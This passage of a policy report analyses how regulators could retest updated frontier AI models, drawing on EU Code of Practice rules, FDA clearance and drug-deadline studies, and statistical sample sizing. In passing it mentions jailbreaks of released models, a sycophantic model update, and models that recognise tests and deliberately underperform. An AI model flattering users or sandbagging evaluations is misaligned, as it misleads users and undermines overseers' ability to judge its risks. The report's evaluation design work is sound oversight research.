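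Developers' voluntary triggers for retesting have become less numerical. In 2023 and 2024, the three leading US developers planned to repeat their dangerous-capability tests whenever *effective compute*, meaning training compute adjusted for more efficient methods, grew by a set factor. The factor was two for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and six for Google DeepMind. On the way to a hundredfold increase, OpenAI would have run six rounds of tests, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time limits to catch improvements from later training. Anthropic's limit was initially three months, which it extended to six in October 2024.

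OpenAI dropped its compute factor in April 2025. Its revised framework covered any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards did not address. Examples included releasing a model's weights, letting customers train it further, and adding significant features. This approach is a much better fit than a compute factor for the ways models now improve. But the framework also listed small updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant" gains, and a developer can't know that a gain is unexpectedly large until it runs some tests. The "materially more capable" test in Anthropic's proposed legislation has the same problem.

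### A decision list

A regulator could combine the written record the NRC requires with the EU Code's wider range of triggers. Unless reviewers had already approved a plan that included the change, the developer would answer the questions below before making it and would follow every instruction that applied.

| Question | If the answer is yes | What the trigger would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change weaken a safeguard or widen access? | Review the safeguards before release, and reuse capability results that still apply | Safeguards that stay the same while attackers improve |
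| Does it release the weights? | Give the model full review without its safeguards | Leaked or stolen weights |
| Does it add tools or run time beyond what reviewers tested? | Repeat the dangerous-capability tests at the new settings | Tools that customers build themselves |
| Does it involve further training or a new system prompt? | Run a short test of dangerous abilities and refusals; send any score above the tier boundary to full review | Abilities outside the test, or that weak elicitation fails to bring out |
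| Is it a distilled or smaller version? | Test it as a separate model | Copies that other companies distil without permission |
| Does the developer want to use a different test? | Get the regulator's approval for the test first | An approved test that has become too easy |
| Has an incident, jailbreak or better test undermined the last review? | Reassess the model now, even if nothing in it has changed | Weaknesses that nobody has reported |
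| None of these? | Release the change, record the reasons and report it in a regular summary | Harm that builds up over many small changes |

A short test can check for the wrong danger. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. A test of hacking or weapons knowledge wouldn't have revealed this fault. The regulator should therefore add tests as new kinds of failure appear.

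If the list had applied in 2026, Anthropic could have added its new classifier to Fable 5 immediately, because the classifier strengthened a safeguard. The jailbreak would still have required a reassessment of the model. Opening Mythos 5 to the public would have required a review of its safeguards first, even with its parameters unchanged.

The developer would usually answer these questions itself, so the regulator should inspect a sample of the "no" answers, including changes that the developer considered too minor to test. The regulator should give experienced reviewers enough time to repeat some of the tests and compare the developer's list of changes with its internal logs. At San Onofre, the items missing from the screening were in the plant's own safety report, but the inspectors had to notice the omission.

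## Testing a claim that a new model is no riskier than a reviewed one

Under the decision list above, a further-trained model that scores above the tier boundary goes to full review. A developer whose flagship is over that boundary would face a full review for nearly every successor, even a cheaper, slightly less capable one. To avoid this, the developer can try to show that the new model is no riskier than a *reference model* that reviewers have already examined. The FDA has accepted this kind of argument for medical devices since 1976, and the EU's Code of Practice accepts a version of it for AI.

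### How device clearance works

The FDA's process is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires a manufacturer to notify the agency before it sells a new device. The manufacturer chooses a predicate, usually a device that the FDA has already cleared. FDA staff check that the two devices have the same intended use, and then compare their technology. A device with different technology can still qualify if the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer's data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

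A catheter made of a new plastic, for example, might snap or irritate the patient's tissue, but any catheter might do that, so the manufacturer can answer the FDA's questions with laboratory tests of strength and tissue reaction. If the device contains software, the FDA also wants evidence that the manufacturer has tested the software.

Clearance therefore establishes that a device is similar to another one, which is reassuring only if the other one is safe. Many early predicates had never been reviewed for safety, because the 1976 law let manufacturers use devices already on sale as predicates. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, concluded that clearance is not a finding that a device is safe or effective. It recommended replacing the process because adjustments could not turn a test of similarity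 into a test of safety. The committee did not claim that cleared devices were generally dangerous, and the FDA kept the process.

### What recalls show

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious injury or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had gone through clearance and 21 (19%) through the stricter approval process. This is weaker evidence against clearance than it looks, because the FDA clears far more devices than it approves. According to *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026), the agency let roughly 950 devices onto the market each quarter between 2016 and 2025, and about 750 of them (79%) went through clearance. If the share was similar in the earlier period, cleared devices had serious recalls roughly in proportion to their numbers. That is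 still a little worrying, because the riskiest kinds of device go through approval, so one would expect cleared devices to have proportionally fewer serious recalls.

A later study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), addresses more directly whether a bad reference leads to a bad successor. Kadakia and colleagues started with 156 cleared devices that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those devices (44%) had relied on a predicate with a serious recall of its own. Recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as similar predicates with no such recall to lead to a new device that later had a serious recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

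The study was observational, so part of the gap may come from types of device or manufacturers that are riskier anyway. But even the low end of the interval is a large effect, and a regulator can act on it without knowing the cause. An AI regulator should at least refuse a reference model that has had a serious safety failure until the developer shows that the new model doesn't have the same fault.

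The FDA already uses clearance for AI-enabled medical devices. Kim finds that 96% of the more than 1,200 on the market took this route, and that the yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. He argues that substantial equivalence cannot work for machine learning, because a trained model is a set of statistical relationships and nobody can compare two of them as they would two catheters. He has a point, since two programs that read the same X-rays for the same purpose may make mistakes on different patients. But the 96% figure doesn't show how often the FDA's comparisons were mistaken. Kim also exaggerates when he describes clearance as designed to eliminate safety testing, since manufacturers often have to supply performance data.

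### What can serve as a reference in the EU

The EU's rules for comparing AI models are in Appendix 2 of the Code of Practice. The Code requires a separate comparison for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify for lighter treatment on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

A developer can use a model as a "safe reference model" only if it knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models. For anyone else's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters, which in practice rules out a competitor's closed model. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model poses unacceptable risks. A jailbreak like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 could provide such grounds. On this point the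 Code is stricter than the FDA's rules, under which manufacturers have been able to use recalled devices as predicates.

Finally, the reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the Commission's AI Office. Suppose model A meets this condition, and model B then gets lighter treatment by comparison with A. The developer skipped part of the assessment for B, so it can't use B as the reference for model C and has to compare C with A instead. This prevents the long chains of predicates that have built up in medical device review.

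The Code does not explicitly rule out using a model like B as a reference, and the exemption from outside evaluation is part of the assessment rules. A developer could therefore claim that B's assessment included everything the rules required. The better reading is that it did not, because the Code elsewhere refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for such models. The AI Office could settle this with a sentence of guidance.

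As an exception, a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can be a reference without the full assessment. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives the publication date as 10 July 2025. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. All three could qualify, much as devices from before 1976 could serve as predicates. The exception should matter less for AI than for devices, because a new model can't score materially higher than its reference, and a frontier model of late 2026 would probably score materially higher than one from mid-2025. But the exception has no end date, so it could still help a small, cheap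 model that nobody has examined closely.

### The three conditions for lighter treatment

A "similarly safe or safer model" has to meet all of these conditions for the risk in question:

1. The developer has worked through the ways in which the model might cause the harm, and foresees none that is materially different from those for the reference.
2. On every relevant light benchmark, the model scores no higher than the reference, within "a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
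3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The condition about new ways to cause harm serves much the same purpose as the FDA's question about new technology. A model that can now operate a web browser might fail this condition even if its benchmark scores are unchanged. The condition about known differences is easier to abuse, since a developer that doesn't look hard for differences will know of fewer.

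A comparison of a new model with a reviewed one has to include their safeguards, as the Therac-25 accidents illustrate. In the 1980s, this radiation therapy machine gave several patients fatal overdoses. Kim notes that the manufacturer had reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. The earlier machine had physical interlocks that prevented an overdose if the software failed, but the Therac-25 relied on the software alone. A developer makes a similar change when it releases a familiar model behind a weaker filter. The Code partly deals with this by comparing a single version of each model, so a good result for a well-protected version doesn't carry over to one with fewer protections.

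When the developer applies the benchmark and known-differences conditions, it must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin. It also doesn't explain how a wide margin fits with a "negligible" error, and the error on a benchmark of ordinary size is far from negligible.

These rules naturally suit a family of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the large, medium and small models in Anthropic's range, at the same time. The developer could demonstrate that the largest model is safe and apply similar safeguards to the others. That seems a good arrangement as long as the smaller models really are less capable, but events in autumn 2026 showed that the models'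 names don't guarantee this.

### What the developer no longer has to do

| Duty under the Code | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Falls away for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Falls away for that risk |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months, for the developer's most capable models | Falls away if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
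| Publish a summary of the model's report | Falls away |
| Report to the AI Office on the model's risks | Remains, and must justify both the choice of reference and the comparison |
| Run its own evaluations and report serious incidents | Remains |

This reduces the developer's own work only a little. The exemption from outside evaluation is more worrying because the developer makes the comparison itself. If it decides that the model qualifies, it no longer needs the outside evaluators who would be best placed to find a mistake in that decision. The AI Office can read the justification and ask for more samples of the model's answers, but reading a report is a poor substitute for testing the model.

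A reference can also lose its status later, perhaps because someone discovers a danger that the original assessment missed. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or bring the model that relied on it under the full rules, including the parts of the assessment that were skipped. If researchers show in March that a reference can help design a pathogen, five models that a developer had compared with it could keep their lighter status until September.

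The five dependent models wouldn't necessarily stay on sale. A developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable has to restrict it, withdraw it or otherwise make it safe, and a serious incident involving a similar model is one of the grounds for updating a risk report. But someone has to notice that the five share the weakness, and no outsider was required to evaluate them. A regulator could improve on the Code by requiring the developer to immediately repeat the test that exposed the weakness on every dependent model. This would take days, leaving the six months for the rest of the assessment.

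### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose, with invented results, that a reference model solves 80 of 200 hacking tasks (40%) and a new model solves 86 of another 200 (43%). The rise is three points, which looks minor. But the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. To get a one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rise, the reviewer adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured difference, and 3 + 1.645 × 4.9 is about 11. The new model may be no better than the old one, or it may be 11 points better.

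The developer could correctly reply that the rise is not statistically significant. But that is almost no evidence that the new model is no riskier, because anyone can avoid a significant result by running a small test. If the new model's true score is 50% and the reference model's is 40%, a test with 50 tasks per model will find no significant rise about 74% of the time. A rule that passed every model without a significant rise would therefore reward developers for running small tests.

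The regulator should instead make the developer show that any rise is smaller than a stated amount. Medical researchers call this a *non-inferiority* test and use it to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one. Suppose the regulator wants to rule out a rise of five points. It will accept a 5% chance of passing a model that is five points better, and it wants a model exactly as capable as the reference to pass 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% *power*. If both models score about 40%, the number of tasks for each is

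(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.05² ≈ 1,190.

That is about six times as many as in the original test, and one in five equally capable models would still fail.

The developer can reduce the number of tasks needed by giving both models the same ones. Two similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and a task on which they agree adds nothing to the difference between their scores. The number needed therefore depends on how often they disagree. If both models score 40% and their results are unrelated, they would disagree on 48% of tasks. If they disagree on only 20%, the number needed falls in proportion, to about 495.

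| Rise to rule out | Different tasks for each model | The same tasks, with 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 300 per model | 125 |
| 5 points | 1,190 per model | 495 |
| 3 points | 3,300 per model | 1,375 |

Testing both models on the same tasks would help in the original example, but not enough to support the claim. If the new model solved 23 tasks that the reference failed and failed 17 that the reference solved, the upper bound would fall from 11 points to about 8.

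These figures assume that the tasks are independent. Hacking tasks take a lot of work to write, so a developer may be tempted to produce ten variants of each. If the results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.3, 1,190 tasks provide about as much information as 320 independent ones.

Another difficulty is that the Code requires a model to pass on every benchmark. If there were five independent tests, each with 80% power, a model exactly as capable as its reference would pass all five only about a third of the time. Developers would then press for fewer tests, but making each test larger would be better. With about 2,080 different tasks per model in each test, every test would have 95% power, and an equally capable model would pass all five 77% of the time.

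Deciding how large a rise to tolerate requires a judgement about safety, which no formula can replace. If reviewers accepted the reference model at 40% because its safeguards seemed adequate for a model scoring up to 43%, the tolerable rise is three points, not five. The developer would then need 1,375 shared tasks. The smaller the tolerable rise, the more tasks the test needs, and at some point a full review becomes easier.

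### China's lighter registration

China has a lighter track for products built on a model already filed with the authorities. Providers must file a public generative AI service if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company whose product directly calls a filed model, for example through a programming interface, can register the product instead.

The Guangzhou city government's guide to both routes, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, confirms that registration does not require a safety assessment report. Most of the other paperwork is the same for both routes, including test questions, a list of blocked keywords and the rules for labelling training data. Applicants on either route must provide test accounts with and without the extra content filters, so that officials can see what the filters block. Anyone reviewing a light application for an AI model should ask for both kinds of account.

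How much time registration saves is less clear. The guide describes the same procedure for both routes, a provincial review and then a national one. But under the national regulator's notices, quoted in Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, local offices handle registration. The lighter route is popular. At the end of April 2026, China had 868 filed services and 530 registered products, according to Mondaq. By the end of October, the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), so registrations had grown by 80% and filings by 43%.

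China also has trouble deciding when a product has changed too much to qualify for registration, the lighter route. According to Mondaq, a product usually remains eligible if a company writes new prompts or connects the model to its documents, but substantial retraining that produces an independently controlled model may require a filing. No public rule sets a numerical threshold for retraining. Tools are another gap, because a company could apparently register an agent that calls a filed model without retraining it, even if the agent can do things the original service could not.

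The Chinese system mostly regulates content. Providers must respect "core socialist values" and keep their products from generating prohibited material. The system's registration route is a useful example of how to reuse an earlier review, but it is not evidence that a lighter review can detect dangerous capabilities.

### The minimum for a light test

A regulator that accepts comparisons should still insist on the following:

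1. **A reference that has had full review.** The developer records the exact version, settings, tools and safeguards of both models.
2. **A written list of differences.** For each one, the developer considers whether it creates a new way to cause harm. If the light test can't examine that harm, the model goes to full review.
3. **At least a short test in every area of danger that full review covers.** The worst result decides the outcome.
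4. **A fresh test of the reference.** Prompts and tools improve, so last year's score for the reference may be too low to make a fair comparison, or the old tasks may have found their way into the new model's training data.
5. **Strong elicitation, on versions without safeguards.** The testers should look for the best settings for each model and match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, as the Code requires for full assessments.
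6. **A pass mark fixed in advance.** The developer and the regulator agree on the largest tolerable rise and the number of tasks before anyone sees a score.
7. **An attack on the safeguards.** This should include every jailbreak known to have worked on the reference.
8. **Some open-ended testing.** Testers read a sample of the model's work for abilities that the benchmarks don't measure, and for signs that the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.
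9. **An outside check.** The regulator or an independent evaluator repeats a random part of the tests.

A light test is most likely to go wrong in elicitation. In a hypothetical case, a reviewed model and a new model both score 40% when they get one quick attempt at each task. With an hour per task and better tools, the reviewed model reaches 45% and the new model 60%. Adding more tasks to the quick test would not have revealed this gap.

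Having an outsider repeat some of the developer's tests restores part of what is lost under the EU Code. The outsider can repeat just a few, because a developer that doesn't know which tests will be repeated has a reason to report all of them honestly.

These checks may take more than the 15 person-days that the earlier staffing illustration allowed for a lighter review. Computers can run and score several hundred tasks with little human help, but people have to attack the safeguards and read the model's work. If the regulator doesn't have enough staff, it should admit fewer models to the lighter track before it drops any of the checks.

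OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra would have been a good candidate for such a test, with GPT-5.5 as its reference. GPT-5.5 would first have needed a full review. Reviewers would then have run both models on the same exploitation tasks, giving each model plenty of time to reason. If the upper bound on any rise in performance from GPT-5.5 to Terra had stayed within the agreed limit, and the safeguards had held, Terra could have gone on general sale while reviewers were still examining Sol.

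## How fast the expedited track should be

A lighter test of Terra would have been little use to OpenAI if it had taken as long as the full review of Sol. But reviewers who hurry may miss the ability they are looking for. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from drug review, because the FDA has worked to deadlines since 1992 and researchers have tracked what happened to the drugs it approved.

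### Why priority review suits a different problem

Priority review shortens the FDA's target time for a decision by four months. A drug can qualify if, for example, it works better than existing drugs or avoids a side effect that makes patients stop treatment, according to the FDA's *Priority Review*. Under the FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2013), reviewers assign every application to the priority or standard track, even if the company hasn't asked for priority.

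A drug doesn't have to be low-risk to qualify for priority review. It may be a new kind of molecule with serious side effects, while a slight variation on a familiar drug is probably safer but gets the full ten-month review. The record of priority review is therefore weak evidence on whether small changes to AI models can safely be reviewed quickly.

Priority review would be a better precedent for an AI model with urgent benefits. Suppose a new model is far better than its predecessors at repairing software flaws, and defenders need it before attackers get something similar. The regulator could assign more testers to that model and still run every test.

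The FDA's timetable also depends on the clinical trials that companies run before the clock starts. These often take years, and priority review doesn't shorten them. FDA reviewers mostly examine existing evidence, while reviewers of AI models have to produce much of the evidence during the review, so they can't cut the time as freely. They also have to sort models into tracks faster. The FDA can take 60 days to tell a company that its drug has priority status, which is twice the whole access window in Executive Order 14409.

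### Other ways to speed up a drug

*FDA's Expedited Drug Approval Programs*, a guide from the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm, ACS CAN, describes four expedited programmes, including priority review. The FDA also accepts vouchers for faster review.

| Route | What earns it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Priority review | A significant improvement for a serious condition | The FDA aims to decide in six months instead of ten |
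| Fast track | A drug that might meet an unmet need | The company gets more contact with the FDA and can submit its application in parts |
| Breakthrough status | Early clinical results that suggest a substantial improvement | The FDA gives intensive guidance during development |
| Accelerated approval | An effect on an indirect measure that probably predicts a benefit | The company can confirm the benefit after approval |
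| Priority review voucher | Often, developing a drug for a neglected disease | The holder gets priority review for a different drug |
| National priority voucher | A drug that the FDA thinks serves a national priority | The FDA aims to decide in one to two months |

Unlike the rest, accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug before anyone has shown that patients benefit. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer based on a modest effect on tumour growth. A later trial didn't show that it helped women live longer, and the agency revoked the approval in 2011. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, was on the market from 2011 until 2023, when the FDA withdrew its approval for a similar reason, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*.

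These two cases don't show how often accelerated approval goes wrong. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers all 52 new cancer drugs that received it from 2011 to 2020. Thirty-three later earned traditional approval, eleven left the market, and eight still had accelerated approval. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of the 52, usually by adding a warning, but only two drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons. Because every drug in the study had accelerated approval, we can't tell from these figures whether slower approval would have prevented the problems.

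A benchmark score is also an indirect measure. A regulator could allow an AI model's release on a good score and ask for stronger evidence later, but Makena shows the risk of doing this without a time limit. The permission should expire on a fixed date unless the developer has supplied the evidence.

Vouchers give a drug a faster review regardless of its merits. Congress created the first ones in 2007 to reward work on diseases that offer little profit, and a company can use its voucher on an unrelated drug or sell it. An AI regulator should be wary of rewarding developers this way. Reviewers who have to finish one model quickly have less time for the others, and the model that gets the faster review might be the one that most needs a careful look.

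The FDA's national priority vouchers began in 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA National Priority Voucher Guide* describes one- to two-month reviews and a continuing debate over the programme's risks. According to *Makary, Prasad lay out priorities for FDA* (Craven, 2025), the agency's leaders had outlined plans that June for pilot programmes that would "deliver sponsors a decision in weeks". Companies would submit manufacturing plans, draft labels and packaging before their clinical trials ended, so that reviewers could finish that work early.

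AI reviewers could copy that idea regardless of what happens to the vouchers. While the developer is still training the new model, reviewers can agree on the tests, choose the reference model and retest it. They would still have to test the finished version, since the last stages of training can change what a model does.

*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of approved products had used an expedited pathway or received at least one special designation. The most common designation, for rare-disease drugs, doesn't in itself shorten the review. Over a fifth of approvals since 2012 had breakthrough status, and the average number of approvals with priority review has more than doubled since 1992.

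An expedited track that works by moving staff to urgent cases can't cover most models, because an agency can't put most of its cases ahead of the rest. A lighter track for minor AI updates could cover most models if each review took less work.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, studied the effect of the deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used approval times for all new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They checked whether the timing of approvals changed after the 1992 law, then looked for later safety problems.

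Approvals began to cluster just before the deadlines. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had four to five times the rate of later withdrawals or serious safety warnings as drugs approved earlier or after the deadline. The drugs approved just before the deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

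In the study, drugs that missed the deadline did better than those approved just before it. This suggests that reviewers rushed some decisions, because if difficult drugs simply took longer and caused more trouble, the drugs that took longest should have done worst. But the late drugs may also have benefited from the extra time, for instance because reviewers used it to negotiate a stronger warning label. The result supports giving difficult cases more time, but it does not prove that a deadline makes reviewers careless.

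The FDA disputed the findings with its own statistics, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Faster review also benefited patients waiting for effective drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Downing and colleagues later examined the 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Healio (2017) reported that over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) were affected by a total of three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 safety communications. The study counted an approval as near the deadline if it came within 60 days of it, and 52 approvals did, according to BMJ.

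After adjusting for other differences between the drugs, the researchers found that:

- Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.90 times the rate of later safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).
- Drugs with accelerated approval had 2.20 times the rate (1.15 to 4.21).
- Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had 0.46 times the rate (0.24 to 0.87).

The last result fits poorly with the view that quick reviews are generally dangerous. Six months is about 182 days, so a priority drug approved in its final month counts as both fast and near the deadline. If the two effects multiply, as this kind of analysis normally assumes, they roughly cancel out, and the drug's expected rate is 0.87 times that of a drug with neither feature (1.90 × 0.46).

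*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which studied drugs for rare diseases from 1999 to 2018, also found no clear danger from faster review. Drugs given priority review had serious safety events more often in a simple comparison, but after adjustment, the main factors linked to these events were long-term use and a boxed warning at approval.

### How much the drug studies can show

The FDA has never assigned deadlines at random, so all these studies have to separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of whatever makes some drugs' reviews finish just before it. Reviewers finish easy cases early, but a drug with one worrying trial result may take them right up to the deadline, and the same result may explain why the drug causes trouble later. Researchers can adjust for the disease a drug treats or the type of molecule, but they can't easily measure reviewers' doubts about it.

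Congress shortened the standard review to ten months in 1997, which allows a better test. If the cluster of troubled approvals moved earlier along with the deadline, difficulty alone would not explain it well.

Safety findings after approval are also an imperfect measure of mistakes. In Pharmacy Times' *Safety Concerns Arise in Thirty-Two Percent of Drugs After Receiving FDA Approval*, Downing said the many later findings indicate that the FDA takes seriously its duty to keep monitoring drugs. He also said the risks emerge about four years after approval on average, by which time many patients have taken the drug. At that pace, the safety record of the first drugs to use national priority vouchers won't be clear until around 2030.

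*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, describes the first study's evidence as suggesting "a potential link" between deadlines and the quality of decisions, which seems about right. The evidence justifies leaving some slack before a deadline, but it is too weak for an AI regulator to estimate how many additional dangerous models a tight deadline would let through. The four-year delay would also be a problem in AI, because developers replace models every few months. A regulator that waited for harm to reveal a bad deadline would have cleared several generations of models in the meantime.

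### Time limits for nuclear licences

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to adopt a different kind of deadline, one that would cost the agency money if it decided late. The NRC would have at most 18 months to make a final decision on building and operating a new reactor, and one year to decide on keeping an existing reactor running. It charges applicants by the hour, and the order called for caps on those fees to enforce the limits. If the NRC missed a deadline, the applicant would still have to wait for its licence.

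Congress had already created an expedited track in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which gives the NRC up to 25 months to decide on a reactor that uses an approved design and would stand on or next to the site of an existing or former nuclear plant. This resembles a track for minor AI models more than priority review does, since applications get faster treatment because they are familiar. It also shows that a special track can quickly lose its purpose, because the order's ordinary limit is seven months shorter than the Act's expedited one, though the two periods may not start at the same step.

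Supporters of the order argue that hourly billing gives the NRC little reason to finish, and that long reviews have held back nuclear power. A fee cap is a sensible answer to the billing complaint. The objection is that a new type of reactor can raise questions that nobody could have planned for. Under a fee cap, managers have a reason to be unhappy if reviewers find a serious flaw as late as month 17.

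The NRC's 2026 proposal to vary the depth of accident analysis, described earlier, might make short time limits easier to meet by reducing the work. Reducing the work is a better way to speed up a review than asking for the same work in less time, provided the omitted analysis matters less than the rest.

### Thirty days for an AI model

Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would make developers of covered models give the NSA access before a first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30.

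Under the bill, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but they could deploy the model anyway if the government didn't complete the review on time. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee. When Gottheimer announced it in September, he said the aim was to "safely deploy" AI, not to stop it, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

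The bill's 30-calendar-day period is tight by European standards. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most model evaluations. The bill's period contains only 20 to 22 weekdays, so reviewers who followed the Code would have at most two left to set up access, consult the developer and reach a decision. With enough staff, they could test for several dangers at once, but they would need the results before they could start deciding.

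The NSA would therefore probably need the extension for most full reviews, and developers would learn to plan for 60 days. That might be acceptable for a large advance, but it would be a long wait for a small one. According to MeriTalk, the bill gives a substantial modification the same review period as a new model.

### What should happen when time runs out

Regulators and lawmakers have come up with several answers.

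| If the review is late | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The product waits | FDA drug review | The company pays for the agency's delay |
| The product waits and the agency loses fees | Executive Order 14300 | Staff may rush a difficult case |
| The developer may release the model | American AI Security Act, OpenAI's proposal | An overloaded agency lets models through unexamined |
| The agency gets a limited extension | Suggested by the Institute for Security and Technology | Extensions may become routine |

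A strong argument for release by default is that it limits how far officials can use delay to punish a developer or avoid a hard decision. It also gives Congress and the agency a reason to hire enough reviewers, since everyone can see the result if they don't. OpenAI's framework would let a developer release a model without penalty if a shortage of people or hardware kept the testing centre from finishing in time.

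The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a rule is weakest when the agency is busiest. For example, the nine reviewers in the earlier staffing illustration can supply 198 person-days in 22 working days if they do nothing else. If three developers submit large advances in the same week, and each model needs 120 person-days of full review, the agency could finish only one review and about two-thirds of a second by the deadline. A 30-day extension would give it up to 396 person-days, slightly more than the 360 needed for all three reviews.

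A developer could also exploit the default by answering questions slowly, so the clock should stop whenever reviewers are waiting for access or information that the rules require the developer to provide. Under the American AI Security Act, reviewers who were running late might protect themselves by issuing broad recommendations on the last day that they hadn't had time to justify. This would prevent an automatic release but delay the model on poor evidence.

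Some proposals put the burden on the developer. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced by Congress.wiki, would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system before meeting the bill's requirements, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Such a ban protects the public if the agency is overloaded, but the developer depends on the agency to act promptly.

The right default when a review deadline passes without a decision depends on whether the developer can undo the release and on what reviewers already know. For full review, the agency should get one extension, after which a named official would have to approve the model or refuse it with written reasons that a court could examine. This prevents both endless delay and the automatic release of the models most likely to be dangerous.

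Release by default is easier to defend on the expedited track, because the model resembles one that has passed full review. It should still apply only to models that the developer hosts and can withdraw, never to those with open weights, and only after someone has tested for every danger that full review covers. If the agency hasn't run those tests, the developer could hire an approved outside evaluator to run them. The model could then be released even if the report was late or reviewers were still interpreting the results, and they would finish the work after release.

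### The shortest safe review

The minimum time for the expedited track has to be based on how long the work takes, particularly the steps that have to be done one after another. Computing takes little of that time. The comparison in the previous section needed 495 shared tasks to rule out a five-point rise. If each task takes an hour, running them one after another would take 495 hours, but running fifty at a time would take about ten. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the main constraint on a well-funded testing centre would be skilled people, since running evaluations needs much less computing than training a model.

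Testers need days to find the settings that bring out a model's abilities. Each attempt depends partly on what they learned from the one before, so doubling the number of testers won't halve the time. They also have to read the results before anyone can decide.

The schedule below uses an invented number of days for each step. It assumes that the developer has already sent its list of differences and reviewers have retested the reference model with strong elicitation.

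| Step (illustrative) | Working days |
|---|---|
| Set up access and confirm that this is the version for release | 1–2 |
| Find the best prompts, tools and settings for each danger | 3–6 |
| Run the tests | 7 |
| Attack the safeguards, alongside the other tests | 3–7 |
| Read a sample of the model's work while an outsider repeats some tests | 8–10 |
| Hear the developer's response and decide | 11–12 |
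| Reserve for a failed test or an unclear result | 13–15 |

An expedited review takes at least 12 working days, and its deadline is 15, or three calendar weeks. If a full review needed 20 working days for evaluation and the same time as the expedited track for setup, decisions and fixing mistakes, it would take 27, or more than five weeks. The 15-day deadline would therefore save 12 working days, but the expedited track couldn't be cut to a few days without dropping one of the checks.

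The three-day reserve is based on the FDA studies. Reviewers should aim to decide by day twelve, so that a decision on day fifteen is a sign of difficulty. If a test result is still unclear on day fifteen, the model should move to full review. The regulator could have a second team re-examine some of the models cleared in the last three days and see whether it finds more problems than in models cleared earlier. This would take months, whereas drug researchers had to wait years.

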